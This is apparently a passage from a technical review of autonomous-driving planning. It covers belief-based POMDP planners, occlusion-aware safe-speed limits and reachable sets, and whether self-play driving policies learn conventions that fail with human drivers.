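Planning only for the most probable intention can be dangerous. *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a pedestrian who has a 0.51 probability of staying on the pavement and a 0.49 probability of crossing. A car that plans only for the likelier intention accelerates to pass. The pedestrian then turns towards the road, which raises the estimated probability of crossing to 0.65, but the car is now going too fast to stop.

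A belief planner weighs both outcomes before it commits, and it also takes into account what the car will find out later. The value of a belief $b$ is

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_z p(z \mid b,a)\, V(b_{a,z}) \Big\}$$

The first sum is the immediate reward of action $a$, averaged over the states $s$ that the car might be in. The second sum runs over everything the car might observe next, and $b_{a,z}$ is the belief it would hold after action $a$ and observation $z$. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. In the pedestrian example, holding speed for a moment loses little reward, and the next observation will probably make the choice easy.

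Working this out exactly means searching a tree that branches on every action and every observation. With three actions, ten possible observations and four steps, the tree has about 810,000 end points. Bai and colleagues used the DESPOT algorithm, which draws a limited number of random futures and searches only the branches those futures reach. With 100 futures, the tree has at most 8,100 end points.

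One planner that reasons explicitly about hidden goals was tested on a self-driving golf cart in a university plaza. It estimated each pedestrian's goal, which could be one of several exits, a bus stop or standing still, from how the person moved. Three times a second it considered the six nearest pedestrians and chose whether to speed up, hold its speed or slow down. In one test a pedestrian stopped to make a phone call. "Standing still" soon became the most probable goal, but the cart slowed down because the other goals were still probable enough to make passing risky. It drove on once "standing still" was more certain, and without the recorded beliefs the braking would have looked like a mistake.

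The same crowd could not be repeated on the plaza, so Bai and colleagues compared planners in a simulator that replayed recorded pedestrians. Over more than 10,000 trials, the near-miss rate was 0.43% with the belief planner and 1.92% with a simple controller that reacted to the distance of the nearest pedestrian. The belief planner also arrived sooner, in 38.6 s instead of 48.4 s, and changed speed less. The controller was deliberately basic, and the cart never exceeded 1.5 m/s, so the result shows that belief planning was workable in 2015 but not how it compares with a good alternative.

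### What it is worth to know how others drive

*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) measured how much a car gains from inferring other drivers' traits. In a simulated freeway, the car had to move from the rightmost of four lanes to the leftmost. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a similar formula for lane changes, with hidden settings that ranged from timid to aggressive. A timid driver had a desired speed of 27.8 m/s and a desired gap of two seconds behind the car ahead, while an aggressive one had a desired speed of 38.9 m/s and a desired gap of one second.

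Sunberg and colleagues gave the same search method different information about these settings:

| Planner | What it assumed about the other drivers |
|---|---|
| All-knowing | their true settings |
| Assumed-normal | average settings for everybody |
| Most-likely | the one set of settings that best fitted each car's motion so far |
| Full-belief | the whole distribution of settings that fitted, and further observations to come |

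The most-likely and full-belief planners kept up to 1,000 guesses about each car. At each 0.75 s step, the program simulated every guess forward, compared the predicted speed with the car's actual speed, and favoured the guesses that came close.

The gap between the all-knowing planner and the assumed-normal planner shows the most that inference could improve performance. When the hidden settings were unrelated to each other, the all-knowing planner reached the left lane 9 s sooner, in half the time, with the same amount of hard braking. When both planners had to finish in 10 s on average, the all-knowing planner caused half as many hard brakes.

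How much of this gap the realistic planners closed depended on how strongly the drivers' traits were correlated. With unrelated traits, the full-belief planner closed about half of the gap and the most-likely planner hardly any. A driver's preferred speed is easy to infer because cars spend most of their time near it, but when traits are unrelated, it doesn't help predict how the driver will react to a car that cuts in. With perfectly correlated traits, where a fast driver is always also a pushy one, speed reveals the other traits, and both planners did as well as the all-knowing one. At a correlation of 0.75, they closed most of the gap. The experiment doesn't show where real drivers lie on that scale.

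In a follow-up, *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) required the car to reach the left lane within a kilometre and counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or dropped below 15 m/s. Compared with planners that made no inference, the full-belief planner typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50%. A planner that treated each driver's traits as random noise, redrawn at every step, could be very safe, but it never succeeded more than 80% of the time because it could not learn that a particular neighbour was patient.

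An approximation called QMDP often did as well as the full-belief planner. It plans as though every hidden trait will become known after the next step, which makes the search much easier but removes any reason to act just to gain information. This hardly mattered on the simulated freeway, because the car learned enough by watching. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) addresses situations where it does matter, and describes a planner that chooses some movements to reveal a human driver's intention. For instance, a car might edge towards the lane marking to see whether the driver behind makes room.

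The planners in the freeway studies had an advantage, though. They started with the same formulas that controlled the traffic and inferred the settings.

### Staying able to stop

A belief works well for a visible car whose driver might do one of a few things, but less well for someone who is probably not there. If a planner samples 100 futures and a pedestrian steps out in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that none of its samples includes the pedestrian. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) criticise sampling-based POMDP planners for this and point to three collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars in 2023 and 2024, with a car behind a bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck and a turning car behind an SUV.

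Worst-case methods assume that a hidden road user is present, without estimating how likely that is. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) find where the edge of the car's visible area crosses the lanes on its map. They place one imaginary vehicle wherever traffic with right of way could emerge, and its speed may be anything from zero to 110% of the speed limit. The software then computes the vehicle's reachable set, which is every place it could occupy at each later moment. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) would call this imaginary vehicle a phantom agent.

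Suppose the ego vehicle wants to cross a main road with a limit of 14 m/s, and its view along that road ends 30 m from the crossing point. A phantom vehicle hidden just beyond the edge of the view can do at most 15.4 m/s. After one second it could be anywhere in the first 15.4 m of the visible stretch, and after 1.95 s it could have reached the crossing point. By then, the ego vehicle must be clear of that point or still be able to stop before it.

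Every 0.1 s, the planner takes the next piece of its intended path and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end. It accepts the combined path only if that path touches none of the reachable sets. If it can't find an acceptable path, the car carries out the already checked braking manoeuvre from the previous step.

For a pedestrian or a stationary car just beyond the edge of sight, the requirement comes down to a speed limit, as in the earlier example of the child behind the van. Let $d$ be the distance to the nearest place where somebody could be hidden in or beside the car's path, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts and $a$ the deceleration. The car can stop in time if

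$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v \le -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + 2ad}$$

With 15 m of sight, a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², this gives $v \le -3 + \sqrt{9 + 180} \approx 10.7$ m/s, or 39 km/h. Sight matters a great deal:

| Distance in view | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) |
| 10 m | 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) |
| 15 m | 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 25 m | 14.6 m/s (52 km/h) |
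| 50 m | 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) |

On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the highest speed from which a driver can stop within 15 m falls to 8.1 m/s. In a narrow lane where the hidden vehicle may be coming the other way, each vehicle must be able to stop within half the visible distance, so the limit for 15 m of visible dry road falls to about 7 m/s.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested their method at three simulated junctions. At one, a container hid the main road until the car was about 2 m from joining it. A car without the method kept to 9 m/s, saw another vehicle after 2.1 s and braked as hard as it could. Even so, only a prompt reaction by the other driver could have prevented a crash. With the method, the car slowed early and stopped to give way. If the main road had been empty, it could have continued after slowing to 2.4 m/s.

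At another junction, a passing vehicle blocked the view of a lane that the car had partly seen a moment earlier. The method did not use this earlier view and slowed the car more than necessary. Later planners track which hidden places could still contain someone. If an area was empty a second ago, they treat it as able to contain only those who have had time to enter it.

### Controllers that put a number on the risk

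Some methods accept a stated amount of risk from hidden people, which places them between belief planning and worst-case sets. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested one such method in CARLA with pedestrians who walked out from behind a parked truck at random times and at 1 m/s.

Their controller uses a table, computed in advance, of the safety probability $\Psi$ for each position $p$ and speed $v$. Each entry is the share of simulated ten-second runs without a collision, when the car cruises until it sees a pedestrian and then brakes. The designer chooses a tolerable risk $\epsilon$. If $\Psi$ is high enough, the car drives as usual. Otherwise, its acceleration $u$ must satisfy

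$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial v}\,u + \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial p}\,v \;\ge\; -0.2\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which the safety probability $\Psi$ changes. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05 and $\Psi$ at 0.90, the right side is 0.01, so the car must slow down enough to raise $\Psi$ by at least 0.01 per second. The controller picks the acceleration closest to normal driving that does this. Because the condition is linear in $u$, a computer can find that acceleration almost instantly.

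The table shows the share of runs without a collision and the average travel time for several controllers. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.10 in the first and last columns and 0.05 in the middle one.

| Controller | Start at 180 m, 2 m/s | Start at 120 m, 6 m/s | Start at 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
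| Always stops at the junction first | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Reachable sets | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser, a learned camera-and-lidar driver | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
| Fixed speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

Stating the risk explicitly seems to save a lot of time without reducing safety. But each entry rests on 50 runs, and a controller with a true rate of 93% would score 98% or better in about one in eight sets of 50. The pedestrians in the table's simulations also followed the same timetable as those in the test. Wang and colleagues attribute the reachable-set controller's collisions to an inaccurate model of how the car itself moves, so a worst-case guarantee can fail even when the hidden pedestrian does nothing unexpected.

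A 5% tolerance per junction would also be far too high for real traffic. A tolerance of one in a million is easy to put in the formula, but checking it by counting crashes would take about three million collision-free simulations for each position and speed.

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) approaches the same problem by giving the car explicit beliefs about what is hidden. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that lead to outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. The car keeps 100 weighted guesses about whether a pedestrian is behind an obstacle and, if so, where.

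When the car sees nobody, its belief that a pedestrian is present should fall only to the extent that it has seen into the hidden area. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.10 and half the hidden area has come into view empty, Bayes' rule gives $0.05/(0.05+0.90) \approx 0.053$. If none of it has come into view, the probability should stay at 0.10. To keep it there, the software returns each guess of the pedestrian's position to its starting place for as long as that place remains out of sight. When Chen and colleagues ran the software without this step, the guesses moved out from behind the obstacle, the car saw nobody there, and the belief fell to zero. The car then sped up and hit the real pedestrian. This illustrates the argument for inspection, since a plot of the belief over time shows why the car crashed.

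For planning only, the software also gives some of its guesses an unusual behaviour, such as a sudden dash, a reversal or a freeze, to make up for the rare events that sampling tends to miss. The test included five kinds of pedestrian: those who hesitate, start slowly and then speed up, turn back, stop in the road, or dash out. Across 600 runs, the car hit the pedestrian 5.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a planner that reacted only to visible people, 41.3% for one with a fixed rule to slow down near the obstacle, and 27.5% for a reinforcement-learning policy with memory.

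The learned policy took 4.2 s on average to get past the obstacle, and the belief planner took 8.7 s. The learned policy settled on one quick swerve, which never failed against pedestrians who dashed out but often failed against the others. The fixed rule did worst against pedestrians who dashed out, colliding in 86.7% of runs.

### Excess caution, computing time and assumed behaviour

Worst-case driving causes little delay on many roads, although the standard complaint is that it is too slow. Driving 50 m at 10.7 m/s instead of 50 km/h takes about one second longer. On a street lined with parked cars, though, a child could step out 2 m ahead at any moment, so the formula allows only 2.7 m/s, or 10 km/h, for the whole street. A better planner cannot raise this limit, because it follows from the assumption that a child may be behind every car. Practical versions therefore assume that hidden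 road users obey the traffic rules, and their guarantee covers only those who do.

Slow driving also has risks. Sunberg and colleagues cite early automated cars that had covered 1.2 million miles without causing an accident but were in more accidents per mile than ordinary cars, because other drivers ran into them. Orzechowski and colleagues reply that safety should come first and comfort can improve later. They also note that the blind junctions where their car slowed most tend to have stop lines in real life.

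Nyberg and colleagues offer a more satisfying answer by planning for caution in advance. In their test, a car driving at about 15 m/s approached the top of a hill, where its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. A planner that made no allowance for hidden cars could not stop for a stationary one beyond the crest. With a safety check added afterwards, it drove on for two seconds, braked hard whether or not anything was there, and then accelerated until the check stopped it again. Their planner searched for the smoothest path that kept an emergency stop available at every step, so it slowed early and never needed one. The test was one-dimensional and assumed perfect perception, but the improvement came from planning and did not weaken the safety guarantee.

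Computing time was once the main argument against belief planning, since the exact problem is intractable, but that argument is now much weaker. Chen and colleagues' planner took 17.7 ms per decision on a consumer graphics card, and 89 ms with five times as many guesses and four times as many candidate plans, which still allows ten decisions per second. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) describes a planner that runs in real time on ordinary processors. It plans eight seconds ahead, choosing among nine manoeuvres that each last two seconds. Its speed comes partly from the QMDP shortcut, so this planner again assigns no value to gathering information.

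Belief planners are still too slow for simulating traffic. At 17.7 ms each, a billion decisions made one after another would take 205 days, while GPUDrive can simulate a billion driver steps in about seven minutes. Belief planners therefore tend to control the car under test rather than the thousands of cars around it.

The hardest objection to answer is that a belief depends on an assumed model of behaviour. Chen and colleagues' results depended heavily on the initial probability of a pedestrian, with the car crashing in 5.3% of runs at 0.8, 12.0% at 0.4, 29.3% at 0.2 and 75.0% at 0. All five of their behaviours put a pedestrian in the road, so a high starting value was bound to help, and the test did not penalise the car for slowing down at obstacles with nobody behind them. They suggest that a vision-language model could set the value from the scene, such as a higher one for a bus at a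 crosswalk, but they have not tested this.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested what happens when a planner's assumptions about other drivers are wrong. Planners that were wrong about how driver traits go together did only slightly worse. Performance fell markedly when drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less. Sunberg and Kochenderfer advise assuming more variety than one expects to meet. This resembles GIGAFLOW's remedy of filling the road with unusual drivers, except that here the range of drivers is written down and an engineer can widen it without retraining.

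Other methods replace the hand-written model with a learned one. *Vec-QMDP* takes its belief from a network that predicts several possible paths for each road user. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) trains a network to classify drivers as conservative or aggressive and passes the result to a reinforcement-learning policy. Aggressive and conservative drivers may move almost identically until the ego vehicle reaches the junction, so a predicted path alone can miss the difference. Engineers can read the classifier's output and check it against what the other driver did next, even though the network itself is no easier to interpret than any other.

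## Whether drivers trained among copies of themselves cope with people

A belief planner is only as good as the behaviour model its engineers gave it. Self-play also relies on a model of other people, but an implicit one, in which the other cars behave as the learner would. GIGAFLOW's designers expect hidden goals and random driving styles to prepare a policy to cope with any driver. The opposing worry is that copies of one policy develop habits that people don't share, and that hiding goals does little to prevent this.

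### How habits form when goals are hidden

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 1 and the second 0.9. If both wait, they lose time and get 0.8 each. If both go, they crash and get −1 each. Let $q$ be the probability that the other car goes. Going is the better choice if

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 - q > 0.8\,(1-q) + 0.9\,q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{0.2}{2.1} \approx 0.095$$

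So a car should go only if the other is at least 90% likely to wait. Two rules work equally well: the car on the right always goes first, or the car on the left always does. Under either rule, the two cars average 0.95. Training starts from nearly random behaviour, and chance events early on lead the cars to one rule. After that the rule is stable, because a car that breaks it crashes or loses time.

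Both rules depend on where the cars are, which every driver can see, and not on where they are going, so hiding goals doesn't affect this kind of habit. The policy also doesn't have to work out the other driver's intention, because both cars run the same network and training has fitted each driver's part of the rule to the other's.

The average falls from 0.95 to −0.1 when a car that learned "right first" meets one from another training run that learned "left first". If the "right first" car arrives on the right, both go and crash, and if it arrives on the left, both wait. Each policy is doing what worked in its own training. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes such conventions as arbitrary and as working only among agents that trained together.

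Drivers who can't see each other's goals may develop private signals. A policy might learn to drift towards the kerb before a turn, and its copies might learn what the drift means. Something similar happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that agents trained together developed "inhuman" conventions that people struggle to understand.

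Researchers have also tested agents by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, and called it an easy substitute for playing with people. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes pairing agents trained by the same method from pairing agents trained by different methods. If every run of a method produces the same habit, such as driving as fast as the simulator allows, pairing only those agents can't reveal the problems that habit might cause with other drivers.

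### Pairing drivers from separate runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested Nocturne's drivers in cross-play, which mixes drivers from separate training runs. They trained their best design five times from different random starting points. For each pair of runs, they filled 100 scenes with half the cars from each run, and counted goals reached and collisions. Mixed traffic did about as well as traffic from a single run.

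That null result is weak evidence about better drivers. Nocturne's drivers failed most often where they had to wait for one another or merge, and only about a quarter of the vehicles had recorded paths that crossed another vehicle's path. A private rule about who goes first matters only to drivers that have learned to take turns, and these mostly hadn't. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that the problem could still emerge as drivers improve.

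In a later study, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), five separately trained policies also drove well together. But these policies started from a network trained on human driving and were penalized for departing from it, so they probably inherited the same conventions. The study also shows how a wrong convention can cause failures. A network trained on driving in Boston, where traffic keeps right, reached 42% of its goals in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. In one scene, two of its cars each drifted to its right and they collided head-on. Self-play on Singapore's map, which includes the direction of traffic, raised the success rate above 90%, but no map records who usually gives way when the rules are unclear.

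### Traffic from other methods

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests self-play drivers in traffic controlled by other methods. In each scene, the policy under test controls one car, and one traffic model controls the other vehicles. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise earns up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The table gives average scores on 1,000 Waymo scenes chosen for their many interactions. SMART is a network that learned from Waymo's recordings to move like human drivers, and PDM is a rule-based planner that stays in its lane.

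| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 |
| SMART | 47.2 | 30.4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 45.1 | 24.1 |
| Cautious cars from another self-play policy | 40.1 | 8.4 |
| Log replay | 37.1 | 20.7 |

The self-play policy did best among its own copies, but shared habits can't explain the whole difference. PDM also scored higher among the self-play cars than among cars using the Intelligent Driver Model, so the self-play cars are probably easier for any driver to deal with. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the policy's score fell less, from 64.6 among its copies to 58.1 with the Intelligent Driver Model.

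Collisions are clearer evidence, since the policy caused the fewest among its copies and substantially more with every other type of traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues tracked this gap over 100 billion training steps. The policy's at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero among its copies, but with the Intelligent Driver Model it was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues consider GIGAFLOW's random reward weights an effective remedy, but one that requires a lot of computation.

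*DriveZero* suggests that many benchmarks would not reveal such habits. It trained one version of its teacher by self-play, with the policy also controlling up to ten surrounding vehicles, and another in which the policy controlled only one car. The two versions had about the same average score across six closed-loop tests, although the self-play version had twice as many training updates.

### What the Tartu drivers do at junctions

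Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city. In a study published in August 2026, they examined how their simulated drivers treated other road users.

The drivers trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, 32 vehicles at a time in a square 200 m across. Each driver receives the position, heading, speed and size of the nearest 63 objects, but no label that tells a pedestrian from a car. It also receives 200 nearby pieces of road, its own next two waypoints and its own reward weights. As in GIGAFLOW, it cannot see the other drivers' goals, accelerations or random reward weights. The main network, a Transformer, has about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500.

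| | Tartu Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, public test routes | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax score | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Waymax collision rate | 2.2% | 0.43% |

Most of the CARLA deficit has little to do with other drivers. The policy's collision rates there were broadly similar to those in GIGAFLOW, but it often took a wrong turning and ran many red lights. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the red-light violations and attributed 84% to a difference in how the two simulators define the offence. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

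Some failures do suggest that the policy relies on other cars to cooperate. In CARLA, it would pull out to pass a vehicle and meet an oncoming car, and both would brake and stay stopped. In 14% of the 56 failures the team examined on Waymax, the policy hit a car ahead or to the side that had braked. In another 11%, the policy moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. A copy of the policy might have made room, but a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model reacts only to the vehicle in front.

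In 63 junction scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if both kept their speed. The same policy drove both cars. No collisions occurred, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes and the car on the side road in only 41%. If each car had been equally likely to give way, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about one time in five. Repeating the tests with the stop lines hidden changed the outcome in only one scene.

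The policy thus determines who goes first without using the stop line, perhaps from distances, speeds and angles. This works between copies because both cars use the same method. Sisask and colleagues did not penalise the policy for crossing stop lines, because most of these lines in Tartu mean "give way" and a car needn't stop at them when the road is clear. The reward therefore didn't specify which car had priority, and the policy learned its own method during training.

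A person on the main road expects to go first, but under the policy the side-road car goes first in most of these 63 layouts. Whether the cars crashed would then depend on whether the policy detected in time that the other driver wasn't slowing down, and the tests included no such driver. Even among copies, zero crashes in 63 scenes is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 5%.

At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and driving behind as yielding, which gives 85%. But passing just behind a pedestrian is always safe in their simulator because pedestrians follow fixed paths, while a real pedestrian can hesitate or turn back.

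The team's collision records also bear on GIGAFLOW's argument that hidden recklessness makes other drivers careful. In 49% of collisions, at least one vehicle had a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range. If collisions had nothing to do with the weights, the figure would be 19%. When one driver was careless, the other's weight made little difference unless that driver was careless too, so caring more about collisions did little to protect a driver from careless ones. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a crash takes cooperation and that one driver has limited power to prevent it alone. They name overreliance on others' cooperation as one cause of their policy's weaker benchmark results.

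### Half an hour of human driving

If private habits form because the reward doesn't favour one convention over another, a little human data might be enough to choose the human one. Cornelisse and colleagues tested this in June 2026. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to copy recorded human drivers, and then froze it. A new policy learned by self-play with its usual reward and a penalty for straying from the anchor:

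$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\lambda$ is 0.075. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two networks agree and grows large if the policy rarely does what people often do. Suppose people arriving on the left at the unmarked crossing wait 95% of the time. The divergence is then 0 for a policy that also waits 95% of the time and 2.65 for one that goes 95% of the time. Because the reward is the same under both rules, even a small penalty can push training towards the human rule. This may be why such a small amount of data is enough to help.

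Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes with log replay. The policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding ten minutes of human driving reduced this to 1.4%, 30 minutes to 0.7% and three hours to 0.6%, while 30 hours gave 0.8%. SMART, which was trained on all 52 days of recordings in the Waymo set and fine-tuned in simulation, caused a collision in 1.6% of scenes. Human data also made the collisions less severe, reducing the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph from 23% to 2%. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that level.

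Part of this improvement comes from driving more patiently rather than from following conventions. The unanchored policy finished its drives in 3.8 s on average and the anchored one in 6.4 s. Runs trained with the same reward would probably all learn to hurry, so pairing them with one another can't reveal that habit. The anchored policy also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of human data, compared with 0.6% without. The share of drives that reached the goal with no collision or road departure hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%.

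The same study varied the number of training maps, each of which came with the starting positions and destinations of recorded road users. This table gives the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed traffic in the 200 scenes where recorded paths crossed most often:

| Training maps | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
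| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 10,000 cut collisions by a factor of about ten, while human data at best roughly halved them. A driver needs experience with many kinds of road before a convention helps it much. When the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, human data helped less at 50,000 maps, with collision rates of 3.8% without it, 2.8% with 30 minutes and 3.6% with three hours.

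Log replay favours the anchored policies because the other cars repeat the movements they made around a recorded driver, and the anchor trains the policy to drive like one. A policy can also adapt too closely to replayed traffic. One policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against recordings caused a collision in only 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes among its own copies. They leave open how far any of these results carry over to real roads.

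### A reference model that sees the whole scene

*SPACeR* describes a stronger anchor. Its reference model is a SMART-type network, trained on 500,000 recorded scenes and fine-tuned in simulation, that predicts each road user's next movement from the past movements of everyone in the scene. The self-play driver sees only what is within 50 m and has no memory. At each step, the reference model assigns a probability to every action. The driver receives a reward for actions with high probability and a penalty when its own distribution of actions differs from the reference model's.

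The reference model therefore has privileged information, which brings back the averaging problem of distillation. For example, it may predict braking because of a car 60 m away that the driver cannot see. The driver's own rewards can partly correct this.

The anchored driver reached 0.741 on the Waymo realism score, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the fine-tuned SMART model itself. Recordings of real traffic would score about 0.8. The anchored driver is about 50 times smaller than SMART and simulates traffic nearly ten times as fast. Most of the improvement over plain self-play came from the penalty. The reward for probable actions made little difference by itself and made the driver's behavior less varied.

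The reference model doesn't have to be good. One that scored only 0.64 still produced a driver that scored 0.73, which agrees with Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data is enough. In both cases, the human data seems to steer self-play towards familiar behaviour, while the driver's skill seems to come from the rewards.

A high realism score is weaker evidence of safe driving than it sounds, though, because it rewards matching the recorded driver. *SPACeR* gives the example of a car that loses points for driving safely straight on because the recorded driver turned into a car park. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but caused more than twice as many collisions as the policy anchored to 30 minutes of driving.

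### Rewarding drivers for unsettling others

Another remedy uses no human data. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, a team from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg rewards half of the drivers for making their neighbours uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the program runs a driver's network five times, each time with a random fifth of the units in one layer switched off. If the five answers differ widely, the network is unsure what to do or how well things are going. A probing driver $i$ then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

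$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j}\big(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\big)$$

where $U_j(t)$ is the uncertainty of neighbour $j$ at time $t$ and the sum covers the three nearest neighbours. Rewarding the change prevents a prober from earning points simply by staying next to a car that is already confused. If its neighbours stay the same, the increases and decreases cancel out, and over the whole drive only the net rise counts.

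Half of the drivers receive only the ordinary reward. All drivers share one network, and an extra input tells each driver its role. Probing begins halfway through training, once the drivers are competent, and in tests every driver has the ordinary role. Uncertainty predicted difficulty well. The tenth of drives with the highest uncertainty failed 15.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the tenth with the lowest.

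| | Ordinary self-play | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, own copies: score | 99.29% | 99.41% |
| Waymo, own copies: collisions | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan, replayed traffic: score | 97.97% | 99.12% |
| nuPlan, replayed traffic: collisions | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2, replayed traffic: score | 78.03% | 82.39% |
| Argoverse 2, replayed traffic: collisions | 9.66% | 9.84% |

Scores are better with probing, and the gains are largest on the two datasets not used in training. But collision rates hardly changed, so the improvement comes mostly from reaching more goals. The scores are also hard to interpret. The team defines a successful drive as one that reaches its goal without a collision, yet on nuPlan it reports 99.12% success and 9.53% collisions, which can't be shares of the same set of drives.

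In the same experiments, a policy with random reward weights, in the style of GIGAFLOW, scored only 94.7% on Waymo. This is not a fair test of GIGAFLOW, because every policy trained for 1.5 billion steps, and some of GIGAFLOW's merging skills took 100 billion or more.

Probing could weaken private habits, because a prober that breaks the local rule about who goes first may well confuse its neighbours and earn a reward for it. The neighbours would then learn to handle rule-breakers. But probing can't teach them which rule people follow. The team notes that its drivers don't necessarily respect right of way, because the reward doesn't include it.

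### A test among strangers

The experiments above tested self-play policies among copies of themselves, formula-based drivers, imitation networks and recorded traffic, but not among live human drivers. Goals stayed hidden in every experiment, so the results can't show whether hiding them keeps a driver from learning habits that only its copies understand.

GIGAFLOW's experiments did not compare policies trained with goals shown to policies trained with goals hidden. That comparison could show whether showing goals in training affects how well policies cope with people. Researchers would need to train each version several times, because habits vary from run to run. They would then test each policy among its own copies, among policies from other runs of the same version, and among human-like drivers that none of them had encountered in training. Adding versions anchored to human data would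 show how much that data changes the result.

Cornelisse and colleagues' imitation networks could serve as the human-like drivers. Each one drives to a destination that the simulator has assigned, so they could also supply the goals that nuPlan lacks. Researchers could train the networks on recordings kept out of the rest of the experiment, then run the test twice, once with the goals visible and once with them blank. Even the best network completed only about two thirds of its scenes safely, so the test should count only collisions that the policy under test caused.

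People driving in the simulator would be better partners, and the amount of driving needed is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in at-fault collisions from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 nine-second scenes per policy, or about 12 hours of driving.

If the policies with hidden goals stayed safe among drivers they had not trained with, while those with visible goals became less safe, the claim in GIGAFLOW that hiding goals teaches caution would be right. If both kinds of policy were safe among their copies but crashed much more often with people, the more likely cause would be habits shared only among copies, and hiding goals would not protect against those.

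## Whether a driver needs memory to infer what it cannot see

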